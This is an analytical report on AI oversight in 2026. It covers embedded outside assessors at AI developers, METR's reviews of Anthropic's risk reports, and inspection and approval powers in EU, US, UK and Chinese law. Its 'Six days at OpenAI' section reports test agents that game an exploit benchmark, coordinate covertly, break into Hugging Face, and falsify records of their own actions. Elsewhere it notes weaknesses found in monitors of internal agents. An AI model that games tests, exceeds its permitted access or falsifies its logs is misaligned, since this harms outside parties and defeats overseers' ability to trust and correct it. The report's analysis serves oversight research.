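Dedicated teams are expensive, and their supporters say they are justified when the possible harm is large, there are few firms, conditions change fast, and firms have the means and motive to game fixed rules. They argue that banking, nuclear power and AI all meet these conditions. Supervision of banking and nuclear power may owe as much to politics after famous disasters as to good design. Constant inspection is also possible in an industry with many firms. American law requires federal inspectors to be present whenever a slaughterhouse operates, and there are hundreds of slaughterhouses. But a meat inspector applies a familiar standard to each carcass, while an AI supervisor would need to understand one company's unusual systems.

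The number of firms is manageable for now. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Assigning 15 to 20 supervisors to each would take between 75 and 200 people, less than half the number of staff that the NRC lost in the two years to June 2026. Recruiting these supervisors would be harder than paying them. *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5% of Americans with doctorates in AI work in government, compared with about 9% of all Americans with doctorates. The number of firms would no longer be manageable if cheaper training let dozens of companies build equally dangerous models.

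The possible harm is the most disputed condition, because AI has no record of disasters like those of banks and reactors. But supervision would cost little compared with what the industry spends. At $500,000 each, 200 supervisors would cost $100 million a year. Ten companies over the $1 billion limit would together spend at least $10 billion on AI research and development, 100 times as much. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a government should not wait for agreement about how large the risks are, because finding that out is a main purpose of regulation.

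The evidence for fast change is much stronger. Within months of o1's release, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model that matched it in mathematics and programming. A year-long review of o1 would have ended after o3-mini appeared. Companies also use models internally before release, and an approval system may not require them to get permission for that. Giving supervisors continuous access would help with both problems, though Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors watched it constantly and still acted too slowly.

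Companies can also game tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. A supervisor who can ask unexpected questions is harder to prepare for than a published test. Supervisors would still depend on the company to find and organise most of the information, and employees could agree to keep something out of writing. Supervisors' discretion also makes regulatory capture more likely, especially since they keep much of what they learn confidential. A supervisor for AI would therefore need safeguards against capture.

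### How well does nuclear power fit?

By 2025, the detailed proposals were borrowing more from aviation and banking regulation than from reactor regulation. Hatz reviews the main objections to the nuclear comparison. AI is usually compared to nuclear weapons, which have only one use, but it has uses throughout the economy. Software is also easier to copy and hide than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than institutions can respond. Governments do not yet agree on what to fear from AI, as they broadly did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

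Many of these objections are to treaties and an international agency for AI. They matter less for domestic safety rules, where the comparison is with power stations. The NRC inspects American reactors even though private companies run most of them. Hatz found the research on domestic regulation fairly optimistic. Some of it recommends "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its risks stay below a limit set in advance.

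That proposal is hard to carry out because there is no agreed measure of AI safety. Nobody has an equivalent of core damage frequency for an AI model that sometimes deceives its testers, and even for reactors that figure can be misleading, as it was at Davis-Besse.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where it breaks down, because the differences show which rules not to copy. Here the differences are a reason not to copy the American system of numerical thresholds. British nuclear law depends less on a single number and generally requires a company to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. *Certified Safe* mentions a similar standard as a way to regulate AI without exact probabilities. Under this standard, officials would have to judge whether a developer could reasonably have done more, and few of them have the expertise to do so.

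## 2026: outside assessors inside AI companies

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models shortly before release or reviewed documents the developer had written. In 2026, some developers also let them examine internal models and records, and the systems that monitor AI agents. The evaluator most involved was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do without human help.

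From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR ran a pilot study at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. A chain of thought is the text a model produces while working through a problem. It is useful to assessors because it sometimes contains a plan to cheat that does not appear in the final answer.

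In March a METR employee also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, but the models of the time would have had great difficulty exploiting them, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). This work was closer to an inspection than an audit, because the employee tested the monitoring instead of reading a description of it. A similar test at Texas City might have exposed the faulty alarm.

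### Six days at OpenAI

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them began communicating through an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. They reached the files they were after. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

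On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI staff had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the sample left out many agents that had used the message board. The investigators pointed out that their data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators checked this set by picking 100 messages at random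 and looking for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators could not run the main model involved, which accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data and depend on OpenAI's staff to find it.

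OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment. The agreement excluded improvised message boards that agents had been using during training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. It also excluded how such behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. Similar terms would have allowed the Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident, to describe what the crew did but not how their employer had trained them.

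### What the investigators concluded

The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway, while at least one declined.

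Agents had also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The investigators found only small experiments, but they could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications. Inspectors in other industries have to consider falsification by managers, but not by the equipment they inspect.

Another difficulty was the amount of text. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Even if each of the 1,300 or so transcripts had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 36 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the other 5% of the attackers also ran on. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for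 some time, and they tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably. The investigators saw no sign that the agents had lied but were not confident that they would have noticed.

This makes the account's details less reliable than its main findings. Several methods confirmed the records showing how many agents were on the board and that the attack happened, but the explanation of the agents' motives relies more on excerpts that another AI chose.

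### What the public could read

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Their private version contained more than 100 excerpts from raw chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased some others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the gaps they had marked.

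The assessors took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also disclosed a concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this concern had affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. A resident inspector doesn't have this reason to hold back, because the plant cannot refuse future inspections.

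The outside assessors' report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. It was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also brought in other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's account. He was disappointed that OpenAI wrote so little about its decisions and safety culture. The outside assessors could not report on those subjects because their agreement did not cover them.

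A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted a neutral body to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air accidents. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its own investigation was still under way and for sharing more data whenever they found gaps. They thought it had set a strong precedent. Both views are reasonable, since the investigators learned a lot in six days but could do so only because OpenAI twice chose to invite them back.

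One METR employee and one Redwood employee also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. In October METR reported that they, too, had found new weaknesses.

### September promises

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, and said Anthropic would adopt the proposal without waiting for other companies.

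Amodei also asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. That month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

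How much such a pledge means depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish. The companies settled some of those terms over the next two months.

### October and November terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access as embedded assessors. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Outsiders could instead read the evidence and publish their conclusions.

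The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. These evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

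In mid-November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of the summer investigation and with an NRC resident inspector's position.

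| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI, November | NRC resident inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for entry | Invitation | Invitation | Invitation | Federal regulation |
| Access | Six days on site, with data that OpenAI supplied | Like an employee's | Depends on the agreed scope | Like an employee's |
| Scope | Seven questions about a period of under three weeks | METR's risk assessments | Agreed with each assessor | Safety of the whole plant |
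| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay | The NRC decides |

The October arrangement is a clear improvement on the summer one for METR, because an assessor who can search a company's records does not have to guess what to ask for and is less likely to start with a skewed sample. OpenAI's November agreements cover more organisations, which may bring different skills and reach different conclusions. But each works within an agreed scope, so a problem could go unaddressed in the gaps between them, as the corrosion at Davis-Besse did between the resident inspectors and headquarters.

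The power to request a delay to a report may matter more for AI than for a reactor. A report on a steel vessel would usually still be relevant three months later, but an AI developer might have replaced the model by then.

METR's standard policy is not to take payment for independent assessments, though it accepts free computing credits. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it does not need developers' fees to survive. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their assessors, so part of the problem remains that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat, where plants both chose and paid their auditors.

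### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out a form of safety case for the company's models. The part METR reviewed concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings and consists of eight main claims. Anthropic argued, for example, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July.

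Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that conclusion as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

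METR's agreement about the July models is weak evidence about their successors, because whether a safety argument carries over to the next model depends on why the current one is considered safe. The argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe weakens with each more capable model, but the argument that the safeguards work may also hold for the next one.

The reviewers read an unpublished version of the report. It contained examples that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that outside assessors can learn things that published safety reports leave out.

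The review was also limited in that METR's reviewers worked only from the private report, without searching Anthropic's records or questioning its systems. METR had agreed to the review before the October arrangement, under terms that allowed Anthropic to stop publication altogether. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had made no redactions, and that its comments had led to small changes in wording and method but had not changed any conclusions.

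British nuclear inspectors also rely heavily on the company's own documents. Such documents can mislead regulators, as they did when NRC headquarters staff believed a false written account of inspections at Davis-Besse. An assessor who can compare Anthropic's claims with its internal logs would have a better chance of finding an error, deliberate or not.

### A public verdict on private evidence

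On 5 November, METR reported on a more thorough assessment at Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. A large speed-up would leave less time to find problems in one model before the next arrived. Developers also worry that AI might eventually improve itself faster than people can oversee.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

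*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private evidence again gave a different impression from the public report. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it.

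Readers could check little of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is sensible because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the problem worse.

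METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and describe the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. These rights prevent a heavily edited report from looking complete. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. Other experts, who might have interpreted it differently, could not examine it.

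### Comparison with inspectors and bank examiners

An embedded assessor's access looks much like that of a resident inspector at a reactor. METR's team of six is larger than the resident staff of a typical nuclear site, though much smaller than the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks. Expanding such teams quickly would be hard because few people outside the developers have the necessary skills.

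A nuclear plant that turned away a resident inspector would be breaking federal rules, but an AI developer can legally end a voluntary arrangement with outside assessors. Some bills would change this by making access compulsory.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Writing in September, before Anthropic had announced the detailed terms, Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. Gyges also doubted METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

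Under Anthropic's mainly financial test of independence, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money or operations. The NRC also limits how long an inspector may stay at one site. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them know each other, so a ban on friendships might leave nobody to do the work. Disclosing friendships and rotating assessors would be more practical, and a developer could also use several assessors who do not share an office.

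Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatable tests would especially help with the redactions, because a second team could run the same test instead of trusting the first team's judgement.

The banking comparison is closer in some ways than the nuclear one, since assessors and bank supervisors both spend much of their time on records and interviews. But bank supervisors keep most of what they learn confidential and can make a bank change its practices. METR can publish its conclusions, including that a safeguard is weak or that Anthropic has not fixed it, but it cannot order a correction, delay a release or fine anyone.

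Publicity can act as a sanction, as it did with OSHA's press releases about large penalties, but its effect may depend on who is likely to react. For AI developers, that might include business customers, their own researchers and politicians. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident and similar risks. Customers may find it harder to react to a report that omits most of the evidence.

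Giving assessors the power to order corrections would not be enough either, if they used it as slowly as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. Bank supervisors can at least set deadlines and penalise banks that miss them, but METR could not set a deadline for a better report when it judged that Anthropic's was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment.

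## 2024 to December 2026: inspection and approval powers in AI law

A law can give outsiders a right of entry and the power to order corrections, which METR and the other assessors lacked at Anthropic and OpenAI. The European Union and China now have laws that let officials examine AI models whether or not the developer agrees. American states have mostly required reports. The Trump administration has in effect decided when developers may release some models, without a statute on the subject.

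### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the Union. Any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose this risk. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

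Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information, such as the results of a developer's own safety tests. If these are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied, or if there may be a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model directly. The Commission can appoint outside experts for this and demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

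Suppose a developer reports that its model would not help someone make a pathogen, but the Commission's scientific panel alerts the AI Office that it could. The AI Office could ask for the test records and learn that the testers gave up after a few simple questions. It could then have its own experts test the model more thoroughly. If they found a serious danger, the Commission could order better safeguards or take the model off the European market.

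A developer that refuses access, ignores an order or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

These are strong powers, but Articles 91 to 93 don't include a nuclear inspector's right to enter a developer's offices and question whoever is on duty. They also lack the hold points used in nuclear inspection, so a developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission to agree. The duties depend on a model being put on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may not be covered.

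A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, and to send the AI Office a report on each model. They may skip the outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find anyone qualified after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to search hard. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

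### Reports and audits in three states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no equivalent of Articles 92 and 93, so no state official can demand to test a model or delay its release. Large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which gives the office more information than the public gets. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

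Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack.

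*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, defends the law's general approach because officials do not yet know enough to write good technical rules, and strict rules based on poor evidence could do lasting damage. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose evidence that later laws can draw on. But Singer and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, because otherwise officials have to trust companies on much that they cannot verify.

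New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban before signing. The act creates an office to oversee developers within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. New York may therefore end up with oversight closer to bank supervision than California's.

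Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in the weeks before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill adds an annual audit to the same basic design. An audit can catch a company that publishes a good framework but doesn't follow it, which someone reading the framework can't do. But a developer may replace its best model several times between audits.

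In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws that set up a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government authorises to check whether developers meet a standard (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). The governor's office called these the first such standards in the country (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The registry does not have to be fully running until January 2029, and de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the laws do not yet ban or audit any model.

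### Washington in the summer of 2026

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government had been trying to stop states from regulating frontier AI because it feared their rules would slow the industry. The government's own approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a worrying ability to break into computer systems.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

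Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access. Export controls require a company to get permission before it supplies certain technology to foreigners. They affected Americans too, probably because a company that sells access online can't easily check the nationality of everyone who logs in. Anthropic has since resumed selling Fable models.

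Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's abilities. On 26 June it released the model only to "a small group of trusted partners", whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and adds that in early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it.

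### Was this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of President Trump, argues that the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its product will not treat the government's next request as optional.

One argument against calling this a licensing system is that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. No statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. OpenAI agreed to the delay, even if it had little choice, and the delay lasted only 12 days. Officials used a general power over exports to restrict Anthropic's models, and that restriction is more like a product recall than a licence. Actions involving two companies in one month are also limited evidence of a permanent system.

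On the present evidence, "model approval" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI waited for a government decision and released the model after receiving it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly describes a bill that would require approval before release as formalising the administration's current approach. A developer could test whether approval is already required in practice by releasing a powerful model without consulting anyone, but that would be an expensive risk.

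Calling it a licence seems too generous to the government, because a licence also protects its holder. An English pub landlord, for example, can read the conditions and appeal if the council refuses. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and the next developer can't learn what to expect from anything public in the framework.

Secret criteria also make favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials letting one political party, but not the other, have a new model before an election. It has no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants a law that lets the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to reverse the decision.

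### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October, has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI may already satisfy this requirement. The deadline will achieve little at other companies if they can ignore what their auditors find. A company in a hurry could also easily hire a firm that reads only its policies.

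The government's own testers face doubts about their independence. They work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press learned that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

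A president's staff have good reasons to want early news of a dangerous model, and informal reporting is not evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But an office that wants American companies to stay ahead of China may not welcome a finding that delays one of them. Serving officials have described similar pressure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Unlike the testing centre, the commission has its own statute and a long record of published decisions to compare with new ones.

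### Private verifiers with a government licence

Congress has considered giving much of the work to independent verification organisations. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to a LawAI commentary, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, and the news about Mythos helped persuade Trahan.

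The draft would require every large frontier developer to hire at least one verifier licensed by the federal testing centre. Verifiers would assess whether the company's safety framework reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level, monitor those risks continuously, and report to the centre at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

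On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the seven-week turnaround as fast for Congress. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would let the verifiers see a developer's unredacted records at any time. METR had less power in its reviews of Anthropic, where it saw unredacted material only because the company agreed.

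The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* explains that, under the bill, a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate, and another outside auditor would certify that the company follows it. BP's refinery at Texas City had many of the right procedures on paper, so it would have done much better in a review of its framework than in an audit of whether it followed that framework.

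According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, including one in internal use. The article criticizes the bill for doing little to set up the office that would have to do this work.

Supporters of private testing argue that many of the necessary tests do not exist yet, and that specialist firms are more likely than a federal agency to invent them. In answers about the June draft, Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Government salaries are also a problem, because an official who can test a frontier model could earn far more by building one. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting before release, says either the federal centre or private verifiers could do it.

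The obvious weakness is that developers would hire their own verifiers, as polluting plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors before the trial there. A verifier that often objected could lose clients to one that rarely did. In 1852 Congress stopped steamboat owners from taking rejected boilers to other inspectors. The government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but only after discovering the leniency, probably by repeating some of the tests. It could also assign the verifiers itself and pay them from a common fund, which worked in Gujarat.

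### Three bills in December

By early December 2026, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's formal support, and there were two stronger competing proposals. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had drafted the SAFE AI Act. The three representatives released an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

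All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
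| Check before release | Tests against government standards, before internal use as well | Government approval of each model | No binding federal safety standards |
| What officials could stop | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Release of any model without approval | Dangerous models |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to nuclear practice. Its evaluators would resemble resident inspectors and would test a model before the developer's own staff and agents could use it. Approval at release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not by itself cover internal use.

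A different advantage of the MONITOR Act is that approval before release would be a hold point, with the burden of proof on the developer. The act would also give the administration's present practice a legal basis, so developers could cite the law if officials made unreasonable requests. The drawback is that every harmless model above the threshold would also have to wait for approval.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. American reactor owners similarly need permission to raise a plant's power, which engineers can measure to within a couple of per cent. Nobody can yet measure the growth of a model's abilities that precisely. METR and Anthropic were very uncertain even about how much AI was speeding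 up Anthropic's research.

Jacobs said that the draft includes civil penalties and emergency authority for cases of "serious and immediate danger" (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, the evaluators might not have to be in place until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is unavoidable because the regulator has to recruit evaluators and write standards, but it could station a few people in the largest companies much sooner.

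To become law, each of the three bills needs a majority in both houses and, in practice, President Trump's signature. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on a Reuters story.

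### California's auditors and the federal veto

That Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would also override, for three years, state laws that regulate how companies develop models. The three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place, which makes a big difference to California.

On 7 December, the first day of their new session, California legislators introduced the Assure Act. It would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). In an emergency, state officials could also stop a company from training a model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), citing a Wall Street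 Journal report. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* notes that such requirements could conflict with the June draft if Congress adopted it as written.

The power to halt training would let officials act before there is a finished model to release or steal. A halt would usually be reversible, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the last one. The main cost is idle hardware. If 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, a stopped run wastes $4.8 million a day, about five times what a large reactor loses in daily sales when it is shut down. To avoid losing that much to a false alarm, officials would need good evidence quickly, and auditors already working in the building would be the most likely to have it.

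### Britain and China

Britain can close a chemical works or keep a reactor shut, but in early December 2026 it had no comparable power over frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot demand access. The government has not passed the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024. Some general regulators have a right of entry, including the Information Commissioner, who can require a company to let officials in to examine how it handles personal data. Those officials could not stop a model's release because it was dangerous.

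China's interim measures for generative AI, binding since August 2023, require companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Officials may inspect a service, and the company must then explain its training data and algorithms and provide technical help. Companies generally wait for the authorities to accept the filing before launching publicly, so the filing requirement works much like model approval.

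carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, sees a close resemblance to the American tests of 2026, and describes Washington's version as a correction made under pressure instead of a settled policy. But the two governments were worried about different things. The technical standard that goes with the Chinese measures asks a company to put at least 1,000 sample questions to its model and get acceptable answers to 90% of them, and much of the list of unacceptable content concerns politics. A model could pass easily and still be able to break into a bank. The measures also exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do not require any filing for agents that work only inside a developer's own laboratory.

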